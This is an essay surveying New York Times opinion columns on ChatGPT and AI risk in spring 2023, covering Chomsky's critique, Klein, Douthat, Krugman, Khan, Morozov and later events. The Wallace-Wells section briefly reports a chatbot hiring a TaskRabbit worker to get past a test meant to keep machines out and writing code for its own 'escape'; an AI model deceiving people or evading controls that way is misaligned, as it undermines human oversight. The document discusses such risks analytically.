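# New York Times Opinion on ChatGPT and AI risk, March to June 2023

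## The columns, their authors and the events behind them

Between March and June 2023, the Opinion section of The New York Times ran columns and guest essays about ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and GPT-4, a stronger model that the company released that March. The writers included five of the paper's regulars and outside authors such as the linguist Noam Chomsky, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the chair of the Federal Trade Commission. Most of them thought something was going wrong, but they differed on what it was. Some feared that AI's own makers could not control it. Others worried about monopoly, or that society would have no time to adjust. Chomsky and his co-authors thought the technology was far less intelligent than its admirers supposed.

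### ChatGPT and GPT-4

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview" (OpenAI 2022). Users type a question or request in ordinary language and get a written reply. By January 2023 more than 100 million people were using it, according to Murray (2023), writing for the University of California.

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word. For each stretch of text, the program assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training software compares these probabilities with the word that actually followed, then slightly adjusts the program's many numerical settings to make that word more probable. After enough training, the program can also write by picking a probable next word, adding it to the text, and repeating the process with the longer text.

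A model in this raw state makes a poor assistant. OpenAI's *GPT-4*, the announcement of the later model, says that the training text contains right and wrong solutions to mathematical problems, strong and weak reasoning, and a great variety of ideologies, so the raw model may answer a question in ways far from what the user wanted. OpenAI therefore added a second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback. For ChatGPT, people wrote sample conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and then ranked alternative replies from the model by quality. OpenAI used the rankings to build a reward model, a separate program that scores replies, and tuned the chatbot towards high-scoring replies. No step in this process checks whether a reply is true. OpenAI acknowledged this at the release and warned of "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers".

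GPT-4 followed on 14 March 2023. It scored around the top 10 percent of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5, from the family of models behind ChatGPT, had scored around the bottom 10 percent. The notes to *Freaked Out?*, an episode of the Times Opinion podcast The Ezra Klein Show, also list GPT-4 in the 88th percentile on the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, and GPT-3.5 in the 40th. On a theory test for advanced sommeliers, GPT-4 was in roughly the 77th percentile and GPT-3.5 in the 46th. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 still made up facts and made reasoning errors. The company traced the model's abilities mainly to the prediction stage of training, and found that human feedback did not improve exam scores. This bears on much of the dispute in the columns, because admirers and critics could agree that GPT-4 was a next-word predictor and still disagree about how much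 such a predictor can do.

### The calendar

A columnist is a regular opinion writer for the paper. A guest essay, which many other outlets call an op-ed, is a single piece by an outside author. Neither states the paper's own view. News reporters, by contrast, describe what happened and what informed people think of it, without giving their own opinion. On 1 May, for example, the reporter Cade Metz published a news explainer on the risks of AI, which Carmona (2023), in *What Exactly Are the Dangers Posed by A.I.?*, summarised for an economics institute in Mexico City. A day later, the columnist Thomas Friedman described AI and climate change as two Pandora's boxes and recommended a response that Magee (2023), in *Can AI Part The Red Sea?*, thought much too trusting of science.

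| Date (2023) | Piece or event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March | Ross Douthat, "The Return of the Magicians" | Column |
| 8 March | Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull on ChatGPT and its rivals | Guest essay |
| 12 March | Ezra Klein, "This Changes Everything" | Column |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | Event |
| 21 March | Thomas Friedman, "Our New Promethean Moment" | Column |
| 24 March | Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin on AI's mastery of language | Guest essay |
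| 27 March | David Wallace-Wells, "A.I. Is Being Built by People Who Think It Might Destroy Us" | Column |
| 29 March | The press reports an open letter asking for a six-month pause | Event |
| 31 March | Paul Krugman, "A.I. May Change Everything, but Probably Not Too Quickly" | Column |
| 2 May | Thomas Friedman on two Pandora's boxes | Column |
| 3 May | Lina Khan, "We Must Regulate A.I. Here's How" | Guest essay |
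| 16 May | Sam Altman of OpenAI testifies in the Senate | Event |
| 30 May | AI researchers and executives sign a statement on extinction risk | Event |
| 30 June | Evgeny Morozov, "The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence" | Guest essay |

Roberts is a professor of linguistics at Cambridge, and Watumull was director of artificial intelligence at the company Oceanit, as Oceanit (2023) announced on the day their essay with Chomsky appeared. Harris and Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology. *A.I. is 'seizing the master key of civilization'* (Mollman, 2023) describes the nonprofit as trying to align technology with humanity's interests.

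Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull argued that ChatGPT lacks understanding. Klein, Douthat and Wallace-Wells wrote about the people building AI and the powers they hope to summon, but only Klein was plainly alarmed. Douthat seemed hopeful, and according to Carmona's (2023) summary in *A.I. Is Being Built by People Who Think It Might Destroy Us*, Wallace-Wells thought climate change a better-founded danger. Harari, Harris, Raskin and Friedman asked whether society can adapt in time. Krugman, Khan and Morozov wrote instead about growth, market power and public institutions. Not everything that spring was a warning. In *Will AI Lead to Human Extinction?*, vanden Heuvel (2023) mentions the Times columnist Farhad Manjoo, who reported that ChatGPT had already changed the way he did his job.

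Douthat's column appeared in the paper of 5 March, judging by *New Technologies, Old Attitudes* (Livingston, 2023), a reply from the same day that faulted the column's optimism. Chomsky's group and Klein followed within a week. OpenAI had not yet released GPT-4, so the public evidence available to all of them was ChatGPT and its competitors, including the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. In February that chatbot had tried to persuade a Times reporter to leave his wife, an episode that *Iconic leftist intellectual Noam Chomsky says chatbots are 'marvels of machine learning'* (Bove, 2023) recalls in reporting the Chomsky essay. Observations about the older model may not hold for GPT-4, but a claim about what such programs can do in principle has to hold for both. Klein returned to the subject in the week of GPT-4's release, when he recorded a commentary for his podcast, *My View on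 A.I.*, and called the new model's capabilities "stunning, and in some cases, chilling".

### The letter, the hearing and the statement

The open letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), is dated 22 March, but DW's *Tech experts call for 6-month pause on AI development* (2023) gives the day of publication as Wednesday 29 March. Kahn (2023) reported the first thousand or so names that day in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. The letter has since gathered more than 31,000 signatures.

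The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and a government moratorium if the labs did not agree to a pause quickly. They wanted labs and independent experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols, overseen by outside auditors. In the longer term, the signatories wanted a dedicated regulator, tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks to distinguish synthetic material from real, and legal liability for harm. They feared propaganda, the automation of satisfying jobs, and "loss of control of our civilization".

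Six of the ten pieces were already out by 29 March, Wallace-Wells's by only two days, so public news of the letter cannot have prompted them. Harari's case is less clear, because Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, names him among the signatories, and his guest essay appeared between the date on the letter and the day the press reported it. Both the essay and the letter asked for more time, and they are probably not independent warnings.

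On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified on AI before a Senate subcommittee. Wallace-Wells was unimpressed by Congress's progress. In Democracy Now!'s *How Artificial Intelligence Is Changing Us & Who Is Building It* (2023), an interview of 9 June, he said the recent hearings had shown that there was no workable definition of what to regulate. The term could mean the software that connects Uber drivers with riders, a tool for finding new drugs, a chatbot, or a future machine able to outmanoeuvre people, and a rule that suits one could be useless for another.

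Two weeks after the hearing, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of human extinction from AI to be treated as "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and academics signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Unlike the March letter, which mixed many harms and made specific demands, the statement named one harm and left the remedy open, which made it easier for rival companies to sign. It made existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, central to the public argument. Of the writers in the calendar, only Morozov published after the statement, and the columnists who raised the possibility of catastrophe in March had no such joint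 declaration to cite.

### Four questions, and three writers who asked about something else

A frame is the way a text defines a problem, names its cause, judges it and suggests a remedy. A reader can identify each piece's frame by asking what goes wrong, who or what causes it, how likely or near it is, and what should be done. Answering these questions separately helps because writers who agree on the cause may want opposite remedies, and a writer may accept that a change is enormous but deny that it is near.

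Krugman, an economist and Nobel laureate, took this last position. *Nobel laureate Paul Krugman dampens expectations over A.I. like ChatGPT* (Taylor, 2023) quotes him as saying that ChatGPT and its successors were "probably an economic story for the 2030s, not for the next few years". His evidence was that earlier machines had been slow to raise productivity. *A.I. May Change Everything, but Probably Not Too Quickly* (Carmona, 2023) reports that electric motors were available from 1890 but the productivity peak came in 1924, and that the microprocessor dates from 1971 but its peak came in 2004. Factory owners had built cramped works of several storeys because steam power required linked machines. They gained from electricity only when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor. Krugman also argued that anyone who predicts an AI boom, with the tax receipts it would bring,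 cannot sensibly also predict that the country will face a fiscal crisis unless it slashes Medicare and Social Security.

Krugman's two precedents are a small sample, and both involved equipment that firms had to buy and install, whereas anyone with a browser could use ChatGPT within minutes. Krugman had already replied in the column that having a technology is not enough, because people must also work out what to do with it. But his argument is about output per worker, so it doesn't answer Klein or Harari. A technology could upset politics or escape its makers' control long before it affected productivity figures. Three years later, in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, Krugman (2026) wrote that AI was certainly no passing fad, but that nobody knew how it would affect the economy.

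Khan, who then chaired the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer protection agency, thought the trouble had already started. *Lina Khan says that decades-old lessons from IBM could guide the way* (Bove, 2023) sets out her case. She argues that a handful of companies control the cloud services, computing power and data that newcomers need. She also warns that firms that use AI to set prices may collude through it or charge customers different prices for the same thing, and that AI gives swindlers better tools. Her cautionary example is the web of the 2000s, when regulators did little to intervene and services that began as free ended up making money through surveillance.

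Khan found a better model in older antitrust cases. The government sued IBM in 1969 and fought the case for thirteen years. Under that pressure, IBM began to sell its software separately from its hardware, a change Khan credited with trillions of dollars of growth. AT&T agreed in 1982 to give up its local telephone companies. Bove adds a study from CEPR, a European think tank, which found that telecommunications patenting rose 19 percent between 1981 and 1990 after being flat or falling for a decade. This is fair evidence that breaking up a monopoly can speed up invention. But the signatories of the pause letter disputed whether faster invention was desirable. They complained of a race between labs, and Khan's remedy would add competitors to it. She might have answered that the law also limits how companies may compete. She did reject "race-to-the-bottom business models" and promise to enforce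 existing law vigorously in the new market, according to IAPP's *Khan*, a news item from an association of privacy professionals.

Critics found Khan's essay thin. International Center for Law & Economics' *Artificial Intelligence Meets Organic Folly* said it could find neither the regulatory problem nor the "here's how" promised in the title. That is a fair criticism of the essay, but the FTC did later send OpenAI a 20-page investigative letter, according to Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Keep the FTC's Hands off Artificial Intelligence*, which is also critical of Khan.

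Morozov, a Belarusian-born writer on the politics of technology, published his column after both the pause letter and the extinction statement had appeared. He criticised "A.G.I.-ism", the belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable and, once safe, good for everyone. Altman has defined AGI as AI systems generally smarter than humans. Morozov called A.G.I.-ism an offshoot of neoliberalism, the programme of privatisation, competition and free trade, and said it favoured private providers over public ones, adaptation over reform, and efficiency over social purposes.

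Morozov's main example in *The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, as summarised by Sánchez (2023), was Uber. Investors subsidised cheap rides in the hope of driverless cars. When the cars did not come, the investors wanted profits and fares rose. Morozov expected AI companies to do the same on a larger scale, subsidising services first and raising prices once schools and hospitals depended on them. He also doubted that a system fed data from for-profit hospitals could grasp the purpose of the Hippocratic oath. He proposed a government "Manhattan Project" for culture and education in place of AGI. Like Khan, he distrusted large technology companies, but Khan wanted more competition among them, while Morozov thought it was a mistake to hand public problems to competing companies.

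Walter Donway, in a hostile reply for Econlib, objected that a few disappointing companies from the past two decades do not discredit a whole economic system, and that private enterprise has solved problems as large as feeding and housing a nation. He thought Morozov's real subject was capitalism. Much of the essay is open to that charge, since its case against Uber does not depend on language models. But its forecast about dependence and rising prices is specific to AI companies, and it does not require AGI to arrive.

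## Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull: the machine does not understand

In "The False Promise of ChatGPT", a guest essay of 8 March 2023, Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull granted that programs like ChatGPT are useful but denied that the programs understand anything they write. Their argument centred on how intelligent ChatGPT was, a question Khan and Morozov did not need to settle to make their case.

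### Prediction and explanation

Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull argue that the human mind gets by on small amounts of information and, in words that Bove quotes, tries to "create explanations" instead of "brute correlations". A language model, they say, has only the correlations, drawn from an enormous quantity of text. Those are enough for description and prediction but not for explanation, which also covers "what could and could not be the case". They called the capacity for explanation the mark of true intelligence, and its absence the programs' deepest flaw.

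Their example was a dropped apple. A person can describe the fall or predict it beforehand, but explaining it requires naming a cause, gravity. That cause implies claims about things nobody has observed, namely that other objects would fall too and that this apple would not have fallen without gravity.

The premise about data is sound. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, put the gap between people and models at several orders of magnitude, and they call children's success with so little exposure the central mystery of language learning. Even Steven Piantadosi, a psychologist and fierce critic of Chomsky, accepts a factor of at least a few thousand. But in his chapter *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2024, first circulated in 2023), he adds that models already pick up most features of syntax from 10 to 100 million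 words, which is much closer to what a child hears. The rest of the training seems to go into other things, such as knowledge of the world. A learner that needs more data can still end up knowing the same thing, so the gap does not by itself show that the model has learned something of a different kind.

### The moral argument

Watumull asked ChatGPT whether it would be moral to terraform Mars, or make it habitable for people. ChatGPT gave considerations on both sides. When Watumull pressed for a view, it replied that an AI has no personal perspective. The three authors saw a dilemma for its makers. A chatbot has to produce novel-looking text to be useful and avoid offensive text to be acceptable. Because it cannot work out from moral principles what is acceptable, they argued, its programmers can only restrict it from outside. Bove quotes their verdict that ChatGPT shows "something like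 the banality of evil: plagiarism and apathy and obviation". The philosopher Hannah Arendt coined "banality of evil" when writing about the trial of Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi official who pleaded that he had obeyed orders. In the three authors' view, ChatGPT offers the same defence and shifts responsibility to its creators.

The Mars conversation is weak evidence about what a language model can do, because ChatGPT hedges when a company that does not want it to take sides has tuned it that way. A civil servant who declines to give an opinion at work may still have one. The comparison with Eichmann also weakens the essay's argument, because Arendt blamed him for not thinking when he could have thought. If ChatGPT cannot reason morally at all, it cannot be blamed, and responsibility lies with its creators. The essay still works as a warning to users that a fluent summary of the standard arguments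 is no substitute for a judgement that someone takes responsibility for.

On both arguments, the harm comes from people overestimating the machine, not from its being too capable. Scientists who accept prediction as knowledge may stop asking why things happen, and people who take moral advice from a chatbot get conventional opinion for which no one takes responsibility. Boing Boing (2023) recommended the essay as a warning about hype, both for investors excited by robot labour and for people worried about a "robot apocalypse". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who defended the essay, interpreted it as recommending that people study the mind before trying to build AI.

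But even if Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull are right that the machine does not understand, their essay is less reassuring than Boing Boing found it. A program could break into a computer or flood an election with lies without understanding causes the way a physicist does.

### The first replies

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, replied on his blog within days. Downes (2023), in *The False Promise of Chomskyism*, quotes him as comparing Chomsky with people who dismissed the World Wide Web in 1993. Aaronson also thought that language models had "massively illuminated at least one component of the human language faculty". Marcus, in *Caricaturing Noam Chomsky*, criticized a serious mistake in Aaronson's post. Aaronson had written as if Chomsky had spent his career failing to build intelligent machines, when he had studied how people acquire language. Aaronson corrected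 the post.

Later that month, Aaronson turned to satire in *On overexcitable children*. The Wright brothers circle a cornfield while the local grown-ups explain that their toy only seems to fly, and that it sidesteps the mystery of how birds fly. The satire is good, but it concedes part of Chomsky's argument, because people can build an aeroplane without learning how birds fly. As one of Aaronson's commenters pointed out, Chomsky's question was always about the bird, which stands for the human mind in this analogy.

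Aaronson had better evidence from an economics exam. ChatGPT earned a D on the economist Bryan Caplan's midterm, and three months later GPT-4 earned an A, although its training data ended before the exam became public. The result does not show how GPT-4 arrived at its answers, but it is awkward for Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull's description of such programs as "stuck" in a prehuman or nonhuman phase of cognitive evolution.

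Other researchers argued about what a mistake proves. Geoffrey Hinton shared a former student's test, in which ChatGPT had to say how many legs the rear left side of a cat has. It answered four. Hinton put the question to a young adult with a learning disability, who also said four, and he asked whether anyone would conclude that this person understood nothing. Marcus replied that a broken clock is right twice a day but has no grasp of time. Both have a point, and together their examples show that a single answer can establish very little. Marcus acknowledged that the essay relied on anecdotes, and wrote that ChatGPT was so erratic that one example proved little.

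The best-known example is the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to". English speakers know this means that others cannot talk to John, whereas in "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill", John is the one who would do the talking. Chomsky and his co-authors thought a program that works by analogy might get the shorter sentence wrong. Because "John ate" means that John ate something or other, the program might interpret the sentence to mean that John is too stubborn to talk to someone or other.

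Piantadosi reports that models of the time in fact got the sentence right, and Downes found that ChatGPT could handle similar sentences. Both mention this in passing, and a few answers, right or wrong, prove little.

SyntaxGym, a standard collection of grammar tests, includes sentences in which the reader must connect a word with a later gap, as in "Who did you talk to?". The sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to" is similar, because the reader must connect "John" with the gap after the final "to". Piantadosi reports that a variant of GPT-2, a much weaker model than ChatGPT, scored nearly 90 percent on SyntaxGym as a whole. The essay's prediction was probably already out of date when it was published.

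Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull also said that the programs could not explain the rules of English syntax. Piantadosi asked ChatGPT why "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is an interesting sentence. ChatGPT correctly replied that it is grammatical but meaningless, which is why Chomsky made it famous. Piantadosi thought ChatGPT had mostly regurgitated this from its training text. It is hard to test understanding by asking for an explanation, because a memorised explanation can read the same as an understood one.

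### Possible and impossible languages

Chomsky's deeper objection, made in an email that Marcus printed, is that language models work as well or as badly for impossible languages as for real ones. An impossible language is an artificial one whose rules no human language follows, such as one that puts its negative marker a fixed number of words into the sentence. Chomsky has long proposed that humans have a universal grammar, an inborn structure that limits which languages they can acquire. He argued in the email that a theory in physics would contribute nothing if it could not tell things that happen from things that cannot happen. He called the language models' flaw "irremediable" because any improvement on real languages would also be an improvement on impossible ones.

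Piantadosi answers that no learner is equally open to everything, and that fitting a model to data can be a way of choosing between theories. He imagines a physicist who does not know whether gravity weakens with distance *r* or with its square. The physicist writes one formula that covers both,

F = α · (1/r) + (1 − α) · (1/r²),

and lets measurements fix α. If the best value is close to 0, the inverse-square law has won. A language model has billions of adjustable numbers where the physicist has one, and nobody can easily read off the theory they encode, an opacity that also troubled Ezra Klein. Chomsky could accept all this and still ask what the fitted theory forbids. An inverse-square law forbids a great deal. Does a trained language model forbid anything?

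Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*. They made altered versions of a collection of English text, each by applying a fixed rule to every sentence, and trained GPT-2 small, a modest model from 2019, from scratch on each version. They repeated the training five times per language from different random starting points.

They used surprisal to measure how well each model had learned its language. Surprisal is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next, so a word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits. Perplexity expresses the average surprisal as a number of equally likely words. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight such words. Both measures are lower when the model predicts better. The models work in tokens, which are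 words or pieces of words.

| Altered English | Recipe | Result for GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | A new random order for every sentence | Highest perplexity |
| Fixed shuffle | One scrambled order for all sentences of the same length | Next highest |
| Local shuffle | A fixed reordering within windows of 3, 5 or 10 tokens | Easier with smaller windows |
| Even-odd shuffle | All even-numbered tokens first, then the odd ones | Close to English, but worse |
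| Reversal | All or part of the sentence runs backwards | Much closer to its English-like control |
| Counting | A marker for singular or plural comes four words or tokens after the verb | Very slightly worse than its control |

In every family, the models learned ordinary English, or the version closest to it, best, and clear differences appeared after about 500 training steps. Because the counting languages were so close to their control, Kallini and colleagues looked at them more carefully. In the control, the marker directly follows the verb. The control model predicted its markers better than the counting models did and gave a lower probability to text with a missing marker, but the counting models still learned their rule.

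The researchers then ran a model on a sentence with a singular subject, replaced some of its internal values with those from the same sentence with a plural subject, and checked whether the predicted marker changed. All three models handled the task through the same internal mechanism, and the control model mastered the task earliest.

So the claim that language models learn possible and impossible languages equally well fails, at least for GPT-2 and English. But GPT-2 had most difficulty with the languages that have the least pattern to learn, and a random shuffle would defeat any learner. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) presses this objection and argues that the models learned some impossible languages easily, which a model of human learning should not do. On this view, the counting rules and partial reversals, where the gap was small,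 matter more than the scrambles.

The control language has a weakness too. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition contrast counting rules with rules that depend on constituents, the phrases that make up a sentence. A marker that always comes straight after the verb does not test for constituents, since a learner can place it without knowing what a phrase is. The linguist Tim Hunter published this criticism in 2025. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages* (2025), which defends the use of models in such research, lists his paper. Hunter's objection does not vindicate Chomsky. According to *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025), Hunter recognised that his reanalysis left open whether models favour constituent rules over counting rules as people do.

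Experiments on languages beyond English have given Chomsky more support. *Anything Goes?* (2025) reports that GPT-2 usually did better on a real language than on impossible versions of the same language, although the advantage shrank for some local shuffles. When the languages were compared with one another, GPT-2's results did not separate the real ones from the impossible ones. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) is more negative about the models. It used the lowest perplexity each model reached and the total area under its perplexity curve during training. On these measures, each real language grouped with its own impossible variants, and the variants were often easier for the model. If GPT-2 had anything like a universal grammar, its results ought to separate German and Chinese from scrambled German and scrambled Chinese.

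The design of the network also matters. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) again found that GPT-2 small learned natural language better than impossible variants, while an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one word at a time, did not. This is weak confirmation because the experiment used only one training run per condition. But it fits the history of the dispute, because the one experimental paper that Chomsky and his allies had cited for their claim used older networks of that general kind.

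Kallini and colleagues suspect that GPT-2's preference comes from locality, the tendency of words that predict one another to appear close together. People may share that preference, because they also process speech as it arrives. This resemblance would be a good reason for linguists to study the models, as Futrell and Mahowald urge in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025). But locality is a much looser limit on language than a universal grammar. Chomsky was wrong that the models have no relevant preferences, but on present evidence he was probably right that they don't separate possible from impossible languages where he thinks humans do. This evidence comes from small models, and a frontier model might differ in either direction.

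### The Riemann hypothesis

The claim about explanation has since faced a much harder test. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the points where a certain function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The positions of these points govern how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers on it and announced the next day that all the steps were valid.

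Long before this, computers had calculated a vast number of these zeros and found every one on the line. Those results described the zeros and supported a confident prediction about the next one, much as seeing apples fall supports a prediction that the next apple will fall. A proof establishes that no zero *could* lie anywhere else, and Chomsky and his co-authors thought such programs would be unable to establish "what could and could not be the case."

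The essay was about the ChatGPT of early 2023, and developers have since added a great deal of training beyond next-word prediction. That is a fair defense of the essay's description of ChatGPT, but not of the stronger position in Chomsky's email, where he called the flaw a matter of principle. A better reason for caution is that Alpöge also worked on the proof, so it does not show what Claude would have managed alone. Even so, a language model helped to prove this theorem, which makes it very hard to believe that such models cannot reason about necessity.

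Piantadosi also has to give up part of his argument here. He had taken the models' combination of fluency and poor reasoning as a sign that grammar can exist apart from robust thought, which was a reasonable reading of the models he tested.

The proof does not help answer the question about human minds. Lean can certify that a theorem is true without helping anyone understand why. Williams quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that people prize such problems because a solution should require new mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. The proof is so long and rough that mathematicians cannot yet tell whether it contains either. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the proof took up more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge had not yet written a formal paper. Williams also suggests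 that this kind of ability may not extend far beyond fields like mathematics and coding.

Chomsky had already stated a narrower position that the proof does not affect. In a commentary on neural networks, Bever, Chomsky and colleagues (2023) recognised language models as "engineering achievements" but called them "poor models of mind and brain". Settling that would require comparing how the two kinds of mind work, and mathematics may soon provide an unusual case. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a 900-page draft proof of the same hypothesis without AI, and mathematicians are still checking it. If it is correct, they will be able to compare a human proof of the theorem with Claude's.

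## Klein, Douthat and Wallace-Wells: the builders do not control what they are building

Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull complained that ChatGPT does not understand what it writes. Ezra Klein's objection in "This Changes Everything" was that even the people who make systems like ChatGPT do not understand them. Ross Douthat compared AI with the conjuring of spirits, and David Wallace-Wells wrote about builders who fear their own product.

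### Klein's case for slowing down

Klein worried first about speed. He cited Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who works on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend. Christiano expected AI to go from having a large impact on the world to transforming it beyond recognition within years, not decades, and saw a real chance that it would take only months. The blog post *Is the hype over A.I. justified?* (2023) quotes this and other central passages of the column. In his podcast commentary a week later, Klein said the world was in a "potentially brief interregnum" before change became far faster than is safe for society.

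His second worry was that nobody can see inside the systems. People can say in general terms that a language model predicts the next word, but Klein wrote that on closer inspection the picture "dissolves into computational static". He borrowed an illustration from the writer Meghan O'Gieblyn, in which a printout of everything a network does between input and output would list billions of arithmetic operations that no reader could make sense of. Training hides how strange this process is by making the systems respond in a human manner.

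Nobody stopped because companies were racing one another and the United States was racing China, so anyone who slowed down expected a rival to speed up. Suggesting a slowdown had "come to seem childish". Klein quoted a parody of this attitude by Katja Grace, an AI safety researcher, in which the builders think they might create a god-machine that remakes the world as a paradise, but find it delusional to hope that many people could agree to go slower. Klein concluded that humanity must either adapt much faster or make "a collective, enforceable decision" to slow development, and that even doing both might not be enough.

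Klein doubted that testing could make up for not understanding how AI systems work. Opacity alone is not a sufficient reason to stop, since doctors relied on aspirin's observed effects for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it acts. But in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit with a long interest in AI risk, Klein said he was far from convinced that auditors understood the models well enough to audit them. He feared "audit-washing", in which a certificate reassures the public without establishing anything. A system that kept learning after its release would be even harder to audit, because it might soon differ from the one the auditors had passed.

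In the interview, he also explained how he hoped to slow AI down. He thought that telling companies to pause because they might kill everybody, which was in effect what some supporters of the March pause letter wanted, was a losing political position. He preferred a rule of the form "You need to achieve X before you can release a product". For instance, Congress could require companies to explain how their systems reach decisions. The companies did not know how to do that, so a strict version of the rule would immediately make the major systems unlawful.

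Klein also wanted developers to be liable for harm they could reasonably have foreseen. A microwave manufacturer is not liable if someone hits another person with the oven, but it is if the oven explodes because a four-year-old pounded on all the buttons. He reasoned that a company would test more thoroughly if it expected a court to examine its safety tests.

He was less keen on licences for training the largest models, which might protect Google, Meta and Microsoft from smaller rivals. He was also less keen on an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear technology, because it would need some threat to enforce it, and he asked whether anyone was going to bomb Brazil for building its own AI. He strongly favoured public money for research on safety and on how the models work.

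Klein's remedy conflicts with his own point about the race, because a standard that nobody can meet amounts to a moratorium, and an American standard would not bind China. The remedy also depends on how fast AI improves. Klein told 80,000 Hours that "policy is a lagging field" and that if capabilities rose sharply, there would be almost nothing to do but hope for the best. So the remedy works only if the fear that opened his column is exaggerated. By the time of the interview, he half suspected that it was. He was not convinced that the next generation of language models would be a big jump, and he had "a fair amount of scepticism" that AGI would arrive soon.

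### Douthat and the summoned mind

Competition explains why companies hurry, but not why their founders chose this goal. Douthat's explanation, in the passages of "The Return of the Magicians" that the sociologist Jay Livingston quotes, is that AI, the fascination with UFOs and the use of the hallucinogen DMT share a common impulse. He thought people want "to encounter or invent some sort of nonhuman consciousness" that could help them make leaps they cannot make alone. He wrote that this wish is very old and appears in stories about binding a djinn or making a golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend.

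On this account, the builders want a helper with a mind of its own rather than just a better tool. The comparison to magic also bears on control, since a magician knows the words of the spell but does not design the spirit that answers. Language models are a little like this, because engineers write the training procedure and then have to find out what the trained model can do. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025) reports that Klein used the same image when he said that AI's coders see themselves as casting spells of summoning without being sure what is on the other side of the portal.

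Livingston was surprised that Douthat did not mention that the bargains in these stories always turn out badly for the humans. Douthat brought up Dr. Faustus only as an example of the overlap between scientist and magician, and Livingston pointed out that the main event of the story is Faustus selling his soul to the devil.

Old stories are poor evidence about new machines, not least because a djinn has to disobey for the story to be interesting. Livingston's other source is more useful. He quotes at length from Philip Slater's *The Pursuit of Loneliness* (1970), which argues that Americans treat technology as "a kind of whimsical deity", waiting to see what it will do to them and never asking whether they want it. That argument counts against the summoning image itself, because spirits come from somewhere else, whereas companies build AI with money that investors choose to give them, under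 laws that governments could change. Klein attacked the fatalism of the race, but an image of something coming through a portal encourages the same fatalism.

### Wallace-Wells and the frightened builders

Wallace-Wells's column, "A.I. Is Being Built by People Who Think It Might Destroy Us", was more sceptical of the fear than its headline suggests. In Carmona's summary, it discusses alarming stories of the time, in which a chatbot hired a worker through the odd-job service TaskRabbit to get past a test designed to keep machines out, or wrote code for its own "escape". Wallace-Wells noted that people had steered the chatbots into these acts. He thought the panic reflected a human habit of seeing ourselves in everything, which the Victorian critic John Ruskin called the pathetic fallacy.

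Sam Altman said in 2015 that AI would probably bring about the end of the world, but that there would be great companies first. Klein had asked why anyone would keep working on something they thought might destroy them. Wallace-Wells answered that expert opinion contained some soft millenarianism, the expectation that history is about to reach its climax.

He was blunter on Democracy Now! in June. Many chief executives, he said, were working from science fiction they had read as children and wanted to believe they were living in a "theological story". He called their warnings "a bait and switch". While lawmakers imagined a machine seizing the nuclear arsenal, he said, they were not dealing with bias, inequality or disinformation, problems they could do something about. The tools he had seen were search engines that made mistakes all the time, and he saw no structural reason why that would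 change.

That last judgement now looks wrong, but the rest of his argument does not depend on it. He had noticed that the builders' fear can be explained even if AI is not dangerous.

### What the builders' fear is worth

In September 2026 millions of people came across the same puzzle. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent, and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, under human control. Anthropic was weeks away from a stock-market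 flotation that could value it at $2 trillion, and many readers took his post for either a terrible blunder or deliberate fear marketing.

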